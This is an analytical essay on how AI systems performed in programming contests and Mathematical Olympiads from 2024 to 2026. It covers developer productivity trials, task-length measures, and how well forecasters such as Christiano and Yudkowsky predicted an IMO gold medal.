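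The IOI divides each of its six problems into subtasks, so a slow or incomplete program can still earn points. In 2025 OpenAI's system earned full marks on three problems and 65 out of 100 on its worst, according to Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on IOI 2025*. Only five of the 330 human contestants had a higher total score. A year earlier OpenAI's entry had narrowly missed a bronze medal, even though the company had trained that model specially for programming and designed a procedure by hand to choose its submissions. OpenAI said it had not trained the 2025 system for the contest.

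The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) gives each team of three students one shared computer and five hours. As on Codeforces, a program must pass every hidden test. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system received the same PDF as the students and sent its programs to an official judge. It could run code but had no internet access. According to OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted in Willison (2025), the system's first answer was correct on 11 of the 12 problems, and the hardest took nine submissions. GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the month before, solved 11 of the 12. An experimental model solved the other one and chose which programs to submit.

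Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think started ten minutes after the students and solved eight problems within 45 minutes. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, calculated that its ten solutions would have earned second place among the 139 teams. They also stated that ICPC confirmed the solutions were complete and accepted, but did not examine the system or the process that produced them. The placing is therefore sound as a judgement of the programs, but readers depend on Google's account of the conditions under which they were produced.

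There is no later ICPC result to compare, because ICPC lists April 4–9, 2027 as the dates of its 2026 World Finals in Dubai.

Between the earlier heuristic final and the one AtCoder held in 2026, the Japanese company Sakana AI reported that its agent beat 804 people in an ordinary four-hour AtCoder contest. This fitted Imajuku and colleagues' finding that an earlier model did best in short contests, but it left open whether people would keep their advantage in long ones. The 2026 final lasted two days, and AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* set a break with no submissions between 22:00 and 08:00. The organisers also chose a problem meant to suit people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). OpenAI's system still won. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score,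 though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

In the algorithm division, where problems have exact answers, OpenAI's models were not good enough to compete in 2025, but its system solved all five problems in 2026. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists the problems at 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. The human runner-up scored 4,300, which matches the two easiest problems plus one of the hardest. No human contestant solved the other two.

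OpenAI's Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion, described the winning system as a model with a small program around it that applied more computing power to each problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) quotes him saying the model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, and had no internet access. The system needed about three hours for one of the two hardest problems, whereas in tests on earlier contests it had usually solved everything in under an hour. Minaiev also said OpenAI could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

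### How Nvidia's system scored 535.4

Nvidia gave an unusually full account of its IOI result. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team specialised Nemotron-3-Ultra, a general-purpose model with 550 billion parameters, for programming contests. The researchers collected 22,000 past contest problems, had another company's model write out reasoning and solutions, and trained Nemotron to imitate them. They then used the 2025 IOI problems to tune a version for the 2026 contest.

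During the contest, the system worked on each problem in rounds. The model first wrote up to 200 programs. The system then grouped similar programs, picked ten that differed from one another, and submitted them. The judge returned a score for each subtask. In the next round, the model received the best score so far on every subtask, along with three earlier programs that either preserved what already worked or came closest to solving what remained.

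Four rounds like this used 40 of the 50 permitted submissions. For the last ten, the model wrote 1,000 more programs. It also wrote code to generate test inputs and score the results, and the system submitted the ten highest-scoring programs. In total, the model could write 1,800 programs for each problem.

Ficek and colleagues measured what each stage contributed by running their standard version on the 2025 problems, where gold required 438.3 points. They also trained a much smaller model, Nemotron-3-Nano.

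| Stage | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Before contest training, one program per problem | 130 | 273 |
| After contest training, one program per problem | 291 | 304 |
| After the first ten submissions | 361 | 344 |
| After 50 submissions with feedback | 468 | 502 |

Contest training more than doubled the small model's score but added only 31 points to the large model's. The large model gained 158 points between the first and last rounds, going from well below gold to well above it. Those rounds added both feedback and more attempts, so not all of the gain came from feedback. Ficek and colleagues also combined the best subtask scores from 200 of the large model's programs, with no feedback between them, and the total was 505. With feedback, the system therefore scored about as much from 50 submissions as it would have from having 200 programs marked, which the rules do not allow.

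The team accepted a weaker model to get more attempts. They stored its numbers less precisely, which made it 3.7 times as fast but lowered its score with a single program from 59.4% to 52.8%.

The system had the same submission limit, two five-hour sessions and ban on internet access as the human contestants, but it used up to 760 Nvidia GB300 processors. Ficek and colleagues therefore describe the comparison as equal in time and submission limits but not in resources. They also state that IOI did not supervise the run.

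Nvidia claims to be the first to outscore every human contestant at an IOI. Its 535.40 would have won in 2026, while OpenAI's 533.29 was enough for sixth place in 2025, mainly because human scores were lower in 2026. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) confirms that the 2026 winner, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27. The 2025 winner scored 591.23. The gold threshold also fell, from 438.3 to 361.12.

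The margin over the winner could also have been luck. In five runs after the contest, Nvidia's standard procedure averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. All five runs scored far above gold, but at least one would have finished behind Xu. The live score was also within that range, so a single run is not enough to tell whether the special final round helped.

### Claims about programming as a whole

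Lin and Cheng wrote that Google's ICPC result "has immediate, practical consequences for software development" and called it a significant step towards artificial general intelligence. They also argued that the contest requires the same skills as designing drugs or microchips, namely understanding a complex problem, planning a solution in several steps and carrying it out without error.

Gemini solved a problem that no university team solved, about filling reservoirs through a network of ducts. The problem's setters already knew how to solve it. VentureBeat went further, reporting that language models "can solve complex, previously unsolved algorithms", which confuses a problem that no team solved in the contest with one that nobody knows how to solve.

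After the 2026 AtCoder finals, Understanding AI wrote that people had probably had their last realistic chance to beat top AI models in a programming contest. This prediction covers only contests, and the 2027 finals will test it. Understanding AI was more careful about jobs, writing that human programmers "aren't obsolete — at least not yet".

The usual objection is that contest problems leave out much of what makes programming difficult. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) made the same point about laboratory coding tasks in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, two months before the ICPC result. They wrote that such tasks are typically self-contained, need little background knowledge, and use automatic scoring that misses many important abilities.

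The reservoir problem fits this description well. Its statement defines the network and the goal, and hidden tests check whether a program is right. The contestant does not have to fit the program into a large existing codebase, and nobody has to maintain it afterward. Dębiak made the related point that problems in AtCoder's algorithm finals take a lot of thought but their solutions are relatively easy to code.

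Requests in real software projects are often much less definite than contest problems. A contributor usually starts from an "issue", a note that reports a bug or asks for a feature. In an analysis of coding tests, OpenAI observes that issues often develop through long exchanges between contributors and maintainers, the people responsible for a project. The written description, the final code and the tests therefore do not always agree.

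These objections are reasons a contest win might not transfer, but only measurements of programmers at work could show how much difference the missing features make.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

Between February and June 2025, Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, each working on an open-source project they knew well. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to them for five years on average. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

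Each developer listed real issues they wanted to work on and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, issue by issue, whether the developer could use AI. Across 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, they estimated

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The researchers adjusted this for the difficulty the developers had forecast. Because the developers defined the tasks before the random draw, AI could not make them look more productive just by producing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces.

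Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut their time by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning researchers 38%.

Sixteen developers are a small sample, and they reported their own working times. They also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for an assistant to add. Only 44% had previously used Cursor, the main AI code editor in the study. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warned against applying the result to other kinds of programming or to later models, because many of the contributing factors were specific to this setting.

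METR (2025) later wrote that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers". That seems right, because the difference between what the developers believed and what the researchers measured was about 39 percentage points, much larger than the slowdown.

Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI made participants 56% faster at writing a basic web server. The server had to pass a set of automatic tests that participants could see. Like a contest problem, the task was small, self-contained and easy to check. The contrast with Becker and colleagues' own result is what critics of contests would have expected, but it can't isolate the effect of the task because the two studies also differed in their participants and tools.

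METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) reported that tasks now took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new recruits 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may not have changed either group's speed.

The researchers considered these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding issues that would take AI two hours and a person 20. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. The missing developers and tasks were probably those that benefited most from AI, so AI probably saved more time than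 estimated. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

A later METR survey (2026) asked about the value of people's work as well as its speed. Respondents said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. But the March 2025 figure falls in the period when the earlier trial measured a slowdown. Although that trial measured speed rather than value and studied different people, it is a good reason to distrust the size of the reported gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

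### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified, the best-known test of AI on real code, gives a model an open-source project's code and an issue from that project. The model writes a change to the code, called a patch, and automatic tests check whether it fixes the problem. The model has to work with a large existing program, which is one part of software work that contests lack.

A live programming final does not include the human review that code gets in a real project. METR asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches. According to The Decoder, they maintained scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used Python projects. METR (2026) found that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests.

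Maintainers also reject some good human work, so METR had them judge patches written by people and adjusted the result to account for this. According to daily.dev's summary of the study, the maintainers' approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score. They objected to poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and sometimes a patch's failure to achieve its main purpose.

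These patches came from models released between mid-2024 and the second half of 2025. The models had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can reply to a reviewer and revise the work, so METR did not treat the rejections as a fundamental limit on AI's abilities. The Nvidia result suggests that revising can help a lot, at least when the feedback is a precise score. A maintainer's comment that code is hard to follow gives a model less guidance.

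Automatic tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI points out that developers usually write a test to check one particular change, so it may reject a different solution that works equally well. A score on real code can therefore be too low or too high, though in METR's review the errors from lenient tests were large enough that correcting them halved the apparent success rate.

### Measuring tasks by their length

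METR's other main measure uses the time a task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task. They then fit a curve to an AI system's successes and failures and find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

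where *t* is the human time, *h* is the length at which the chance is 50%, and *k* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1 and *h* is one hour, the system completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The formula resembles the Elo formula, with hours of human work in place of an opponent's strength.

In early 2025 METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% length was about 50 minutes and that the figure for leading models had doubled roughly every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the main models in the first developer trial, where tasks averaged two hours. With *k* set to 1, the formula gives it about a 29% chance of completing a two-hour task alone. On that evidence, a developer who gave it such a task would usually have had to fix or redo the result.

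Contest ratings did not predict this result. OpenAI had announced o3's very high Codeforces rating two months before the trial began. The developers mostly used Claude, so the trial did not test o3 itself. Still, someone who judged AI assistance in general by the best contest result of the time would have expected it to save a lot of time.

The measure has to be updated regularly as models improve. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Estimates for the strongest models had previously depended on the few long tasks in the collection.

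### The rewrites of 2026

By mid-2026 programmers were giving AI far larger jobs than any in METR's trials. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the work took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude.

That is almost 49,000 lines a day, more than one person could read carefully. The engineer must have relied heavily on automatic checks, and a port is well suited to them. The old program already defines what the new one should do, so a developer can run both and compare the results. The job also divides into many pieces that an agent can translate and test separately. The Bun port involved a large codebase, which contests lack, but it had few of the vague requirements that contests also leave out.

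GitHub rewrote the software behind its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer did most of the work with support from a team. He estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

Nobody repeated either project without AI, so the savings are the engineers' own estimates, and METR's first trial showed how unreliable such estimates can be. But an error like the one in that trial would not change the conclusion here, because the saving would still be large if the GitHub estimate were double the true figure. It is too early to judge maintenance, because the problems with code that is hard to understand appear over years, as people try to change it.

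OpenAI's figures for its own researchers cover a wider mix of work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly by type of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Staff chose which tasks to hand over, so these are not success rates for research as a whole, and a change in what they chose could explain part of the increase since March.

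### The lag, and which measure predicted it

Sumner's account of the Bun port came about 19 months after the announcement of o3's contest rating and ten months after the perfect ICPC score. A lag of one to two years is therefore a fair summary for large programming jobs with a clear test of success, but not for programming in general. GPT-4 was already useful for everyday code when its Codeforces rating was near the bottom. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, still failed at three quarters of the serving-code tasks 13 months after an OpenAI system had solved every problem at the ICPC.

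Lin and Cheng's claim about software development came true in substance well within the five-year window, though "immediate" was too strong. Their result was only modest evidence for the claim, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1, because a system trained to solve hard, self-contained problems was likely to do well at the ICPC whether or not it could work in a large project. OpenAI's result was somewhat better evidence because GPT-5, which programmers were already using, solved 11 of the problems. Claude, which did the Bun port, had none of these placings, so the contest results and the software work came from similar kinds of model rather than the same one.

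Task length gave a better idea of timing. If the 50% length was 50 minutes in February 2025 and doubled every seven months, it would have reached about six hours by October 2026:

50 minutes × 2^(20/7) ≈ 362 minutes

OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% success rate at slightly under three hours for its mix of research tasks. The projected length was therefore about double the actual one, which is reasonable for a forecast made 20 months ahead from a different set of tasks. The projection was much less accurate for the rewrites, which would have taken people months or years, because agents could divide them into short pieces and check each one.

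Tests on real code got the direction of progress right but overstated how much finished work the models could deliver, and METR published its correction only in March 2026. Contest placings had a different weakness: they rose from the middle of the IOI field to near the top in a single year, then reached a perfect ICPC score, after which that contest could not measure further progress. Placings showed early that general-purpose models could learn very difficult programming. But the length of tasks models could complete, checked against trials of people doing their normal work, would have been better for forecasting when AI would save programmers time.

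## Forecasts of a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal

Several people published probabilities that an AI system would reach the IMO gold medal threshold years before one did. One of them, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, also published how far a gold would change his views about AI in general. This is unusual, as most people who interpret contest results do so only afterwards, and few of them give a probability beforehand.

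### What gold requires

The IMO's six problems ask for proofs. Problems 1 and 4 are usually the easiest, and 3 and 6 the hardest. Because the gold threshold varies, a machine that earned either full marks or none on each problem would have needed to solve four problems for gold in 2021 but five in 2024 and 2025.

The IMO Grand Challenge, a public contest for AI developers, turned this into a precise target. A program receives the problems in a formal language and has as much time as the human contestants to return proofs that a computer can check. It gets no partial credit, and its developers must release it as open source before the first day of the IMO. Yudkowsky disliked the open-source requirement because a company could build a gold-level system and not release it. He and Christiano left that requirement out of their bet.

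### The bet

In November 2021, while debating how suddenly AI would advance, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a near-term question on which they disagreed. Yudkowsky suspected that one missing idea was holding back theorem proving, just as Go programs had been held back until they combined neural networks with tree search. He would not have been surprised by a run of startling results in 2023 and a gold medal in 2024.

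Christiano, who had been at the IMO in 2008, first said the Grand Challenge was much more than five years away, then gave it less than 4% by the end of 2025. He then went through the contests from 2011 to 2020 and imagined how a very impressive theorem prover would do. He thought it could win gold in two of the ten years, might just manage it in four, and would probably fail in the other four. Gold had required only four solved problems more often than he remembered, so he raised his estimate to 8%. Yudkowsky's estimate was at least 16%. At the time, the forecasting site Metaculus gave the Grand Challenge about an 8% chance by 2025, with a median date of 2039.

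Christiano set out the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet covered the four contests from 2022 to 2025, and the stake was "epistemic credit", measured in bits:

credit = log₂(winner's probability of what happened / loser's probability of it)

A gold would earn Yudkowsky log₂(16/8) = 1 bit, and four years without one would earn Christiano log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano first suggested that one bit should double the weight people gave to Yudkowsky's views relative to his own. A commenter objected that neither man had studied the question much, and proposed a factor of 1.05 instead of 2. Christiano largely agreed and moved his suggestion to a footnote.

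Yudkowsky did not expect a gold either, since 16% means odds of about 5 to 1 against.

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in at least one of those years. He counted problem 6 as the hardest, but would use problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. He thought machines would find improvised combinatorics especially hard.

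### What Christiano planned to conclude

A gold would raise Christiano's probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. (Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) It would also raise his probability of a hard takeoff, in which AI becomes vastly more capable very quickly, from 30% to perhaps 50%. He reasoned that a gold so soon would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit AI progress more than the gradual growth of models does.

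Bayes' rule converts these planned changes into likelihood ratios.

| Hypothesis | Odds before | Odds after a gold | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 2 |
| Hard takeoff | 3 to 7 | 1 to 1 | 7/3, or about 2.3 |

Together with his 8% for gold, the first row also implies how likely he thought gold was in each case:

if transformative AI arrives by 2040: 0.40 × 0.08 / 0.25 = 12.8%

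if it does not: 0.60 × 0.08 / 0.75 = 6.4%

Christiano considered a gold unlikely either way, but twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 than if it was not. Because he already expected no gold, his figures imply that four years without one should have lowered his probability of transformative AI by 2040 only from 25% to about 24%.

He also listed questions on which a gold would be poor evidence. He called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. It would reveal little about the nature of intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. It could hardly test whether extrapolating trends works, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. It also could not show whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, or whether economically important AI attracts heavy investment before it becomes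 very powerful, because theorem proving had attracted little investment and had little economic value.

He gave about a 20% chance to a bronze or silver medal, which would not change his views at all. A gold in only some years, without solving the hardest problem, would shift his views in the same direction but by less.

### Lucky problem sets

Several commenters thought a narrow program might win gold in a favourable year. One had won an IMO silver medal in 2016 and served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a similar contest. He pointed out that IMO juries do not try to exclude problems that a program could solve by long mechanical calculation. In 2015, by his count, the five easiest problems were two geometry problems of this kind, an easy combinatorics problem, an equation in whole numbers, and an equation whose unknown was a function. A program built for such problems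 might have scored 35 points even if it could not come close to solving problem 6.

Christiano agreed that 2015 would have been a good year for a machine, though he expected most years to include problems beyond its reach. He had already allowed for luck by giving gold twice the probability of the hardest problem. In 2025 he estimated that a program limited to the easier and more mechanical kinds of problem could win gold in 10% to 20% of years. If one had existed for all four contests, and each year's problems were independent, its chance of at least one gold would have been between

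1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% and 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%

The easier it is for a narrow program to win gold, the less a gold tells anyone about AI outside mathematics.

The hardest problem was also an imperfect test, because a problem that defeats most human contestants can be easy for a machine. Another commenter noted that any program with a good tool for writing expressions as sums of squares could prove problem 3 from 2005 in one line.

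### The tournament of 2022

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a much larger group about an IMO gold. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 80 superforecasters, who had done well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 89 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Over four months they made forecasts, debated them with one another and revised them. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

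The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened by mid-2025. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the level AI reached.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| IMO gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH, school competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
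| QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts gave gold a probability close to Christiano's 8%. The superforecasters gave it about a seventh of Yudkowsky's 16%, so he would have gained almost three bits against them under the bet's scoring rule.

One surprise is weak evidence of bad forecasting, since events with a probability of 8.6% should happen about one time in twelve. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they are not independent, because all four results depended on how quickly language models improved.

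General scepticism about technology can't explain the pattern, because the same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was about 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

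### People close to the research

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who had helped create the MATH test, asked his doctoral student Alexander Wei to forecast the best AI score on it by July 2025. Models scored about 7% at the time, and an IMO gold medallist had scored about 90%. Wei predicted 30% and thought everyone else was too optimistic. In July 2025 Wei announced that an OpenAI model had reached the IMO gold threshold, and he recalled his forecast in the announcement.

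From 2021 to 2023, Steinhardt collected other forecasts of MATH scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters also expected scores well below those that models reached. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

The gap between the groups has persisted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

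Forecasts of AI progress can also be too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can make changes to real code, was 88%, while the best score was 81%. Some forecasters had expected developers to tune their models for the test. This forecast covered a much shorter period than the IMO forecasts and started from a score of 72%, so there was less room for a large error.

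### Settling the bet

On the prediction market Manifold, people bet on outcomes with play money, and the price serves as a probability. Shortly before the 2025 contest, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45%. Christiano posted detailed terms there for conceding:

- The developers had to finish the system before 15 July 2025 and could not adjust it after seeing the problems.
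- It had to work within 4.5 hours on each day's problems.
- It could write in ordinary or formal language, but had to choose a single final proof for each problem.
- Only complete solutions would count.
- A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best.

He would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible. This made the bet easier to settle but left him dependent on companies' accounts of the conditions.

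Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind then each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, exactly the gold medal threshold. Manifold's price rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and the market later resolved to yes. According to a commenter on Christiano's post, Christiano confirmed the result.

His forecast about the hardest problem held up, partly because of its wording. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system solved problem 6, which was algebra. Under his rule, problem 3 counted instead because it was combinatorics, and the system did not solve it. In 2025 problem 6 counted, and neither company's system solved it. This is some evidence for his view of combinatorics, although an event with a forecast probability of 4% was unlikely to happen anyway.

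Another market, *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025*, ended differently because "yes" paid out only if the IMO Grand Challenge or a separate prize, the AIMO, showed that an AI had won. After the 2025 results, "yes" traded at a tenth of a cent on the dollar. Comparing forecasts of "IMO gold" therefore requires checking whether each concerns the score, as Christiano's did, or a prize with extra conditions.

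### Whether the promised update came

Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky appears to have published new probabilities in response to the gold medal. If Christiano had followed his 2022 plan exactly, he would have moved to at most 40% for transformative AI by 2040 and 50% for a hard takeoff. By his own terms, the changes should have been somewhat smaller because the systems missed the hardest problem.

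Much of the change should also have come before July 2025, because AI had already improved greatly at mathematics. If Christiano had shared Manifold's 45% just before the contest, and nothing else had affected his views, his probability of transformative AI by 2040 should already have been

0.45 × 40% + 0.55 × 23.7% ≈ 31%

More exactly, his probability after four years without a gold is 23.7%, so the medal itself would have added only about nine percentage points. He had certainly learned other things since 2022, so this calculation illustrates how the plan works and is not an estimate of what he believed.

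Christiano explained his low forecast in the terms he posted before the contest. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew, and that wanting to stay consistent with his first guesses had kept his final number down. But he thought the main reason was that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected, meaning he had given progress at least that fast only about a 10% chance.

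### Missing the date and misreading the meaning

A forecaster can misjudge how soon an AI will earn a placing and still be right about what the placing would show. Christiano's figures implied a 12.8% chance of gold if transformative AI was coming by 2040 and a 6.4% chance if it was not. Doubling both raises the overall chance of gold from 8% to 16%, the same as Yudkowsky's. But the likelihood ratio is still 2, so a gold would still raise the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Christiano could therefore have chosen the right ratio even though gold came sooner than he expected. The early gold does suggest that he was too confident about the pace of AI. He had listed this in advance among the lessons he would draw from a gold.

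Forecasters can also infer too much from a medal. In early 2023 one forecaster bet Michael Vassar $500 at even odds that an AI would win IMO gold by 2026, which he thought more likely than not. He was right about the medal. He also wrote that once AI could beat humans at mathematics, people would no longer be better at anything fundamental. An IMO gold could not establish that, because the IMO tests short problems with known solutions, and "fundamental" is too vague to score. Others in the discussion expected AI that would be very strong at mathematics but, like AlphaGo Zero, incompetent at most real-world tasks.

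In that discussion Christiano took a position between the two. He considered IMO problems significantly easier than research, but not very far from it. He thought the hardest research problems take people a hundred to a thousand times as long, and that other kinds of research also use messier data. He expected that a thousand to ten thousand times as much computing, along with suitable training data, could take AI from IMO gold to research that transformed the economy. His view is a better guide than the ratio of 2 to what to watch for after a gold, which is whether AI can sustain the same quality of reasoning for much longer.

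The ratio also applied to very different ways of winning gold. In 2021 Christiano had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would win in a year when four solved problems were enough. In 2025 five were needed, and OpenAI attributed its result to general-purpose techniques, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. That made the medal better evidence of wider ability than the kind of win he had feared. But Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* judged the five solved problems no harder than ones AI could already solve, which made the medal weaker evidence of a sudden advance. Because a forecast of "gold" alone did not distinguish these cases, Christiano would have needed to plan a different update for each.

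## Mathematical Olympiad results, 2024 to 2026

AI systems reached a silver-level score at the IMO in 2024, a gold-level score in 2025 and full marks in 2026. The methods, time limits and graders changed over those years, which makes the scores harder to compare.

| Year | System | Score out of 42 | Who marked the proofs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 | Two mathematicians, by agreement with Google DeepMind | Up to three days per problem |
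| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 | IMO coordinators | 4.5 hours per paper |
| 2025 | Unreleased model (OpenAI) | 35 | Former medallists hired by OpenAI | 4.5 hours per paper |
| 2026 | Celia (Huawei) | 42 | IMO organisers | Limit set by the organisers |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42 | IMO organisers | Limit set by the organisers |

### How AlphaProof worked

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which is modelled on AlphaZero. Its input is a list of the facts it has and the goals it still has to prove, instead of a board position. Its moves are "tactics", short Lean commands that advance the proof by one step. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain,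 and a tree search explores the most promising tactics.

AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses in training, which favours short proofs. If a proof splits into two parts that need five and nine more tactics, AlphaProof values the position at −9, counting only the longer part.

Mathematics, unlike a board game, has no single starting position to practise from, and people had written few problems in Lean. Google DeepMind therefore had a language model translate about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Even a bad translation was useful, because AlphaProof could practise by trying to prove or disprove any valid statement. Lean also shows at once whether a step is valid, which made tree search more practical than it was for DeepSeek's researchers, who tried it on ordinary text.

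AlphaProof kept learning during the 2024 contest. For each hard problem, a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof trained on these until it could prove the original. Each of its three solutions took two to three days.

People translated the problems into Lean. In a side experiment, Google DeepMind's automatic translator handled all three problems that AlphaProof solved, so this human help mattered less than it might seem. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. For these, a Gemini model proposed 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried to disprove the wrong ones. It eliminated 99% of them for problem 1 but only 7% for problem 6.

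A second specialised system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled the geometry problem. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports that it could solve 84% of the IMO's geometry problems from the previous 25 years. The system solved the 2024 problem within 19 seconds of receiving the translation, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

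Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems, marked the proofs. They gave full marks for four problems, for a total of 28 points, one short of a gold medal.

Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics, where AlphaProof was typically weak. With its largest computing budget, it solved 76% of past IMO problems in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics. Hubert and colleagues also pointed out that contest problems use a fixed set of concepts, while research mathematicians have to create new ones.

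### Tests set before the 2025 contest

Shortly before the 2025 IMO, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, wrote down what each possible result would mean. He called medals "a fickle metric" because people and machines find different problems hard.

His main example was problem 6 from 2024, which only five contestants had solved. The task was to prove that any function with one property must also have another. A person would prove general facts about such functions, perhaps starting with the fact that they never take the same value twice, and build on those. AlphaProof instead applied the given property over and over, producing what amounted to a long and tedious case-by-case analysis. The organisers' guide for markers contained seven solutions, none of them like AlphaProof's.

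Gowers had been more impressed, and said that one "non-obvious construction" was well beyond what he had thought possible. But Burnham was asking whether the method would work on problems that matter to mathematicians, and he suspected that most mathematicians would consider this kind of grinding a dead end. The two combinatorics problems that AlphaProof missed did not seem solvable by grinding.

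Burnham then set out how he would read the results:

- If AlphaProof solved two to four problems and language models one or two, there might have been no progress, or the problems might have been unusually hard for machines.
- A gold for AlphaProof might also reveal nothing new, if it could grind out enough of the problems.
- A silver or gold for a language model would show that such models had improved at writing proofs. This would help mathematicians, but its wider importance would be unclear.
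- A creative solution would be the most important result, because it would suggest that AI could go beyond its training in other fields too.

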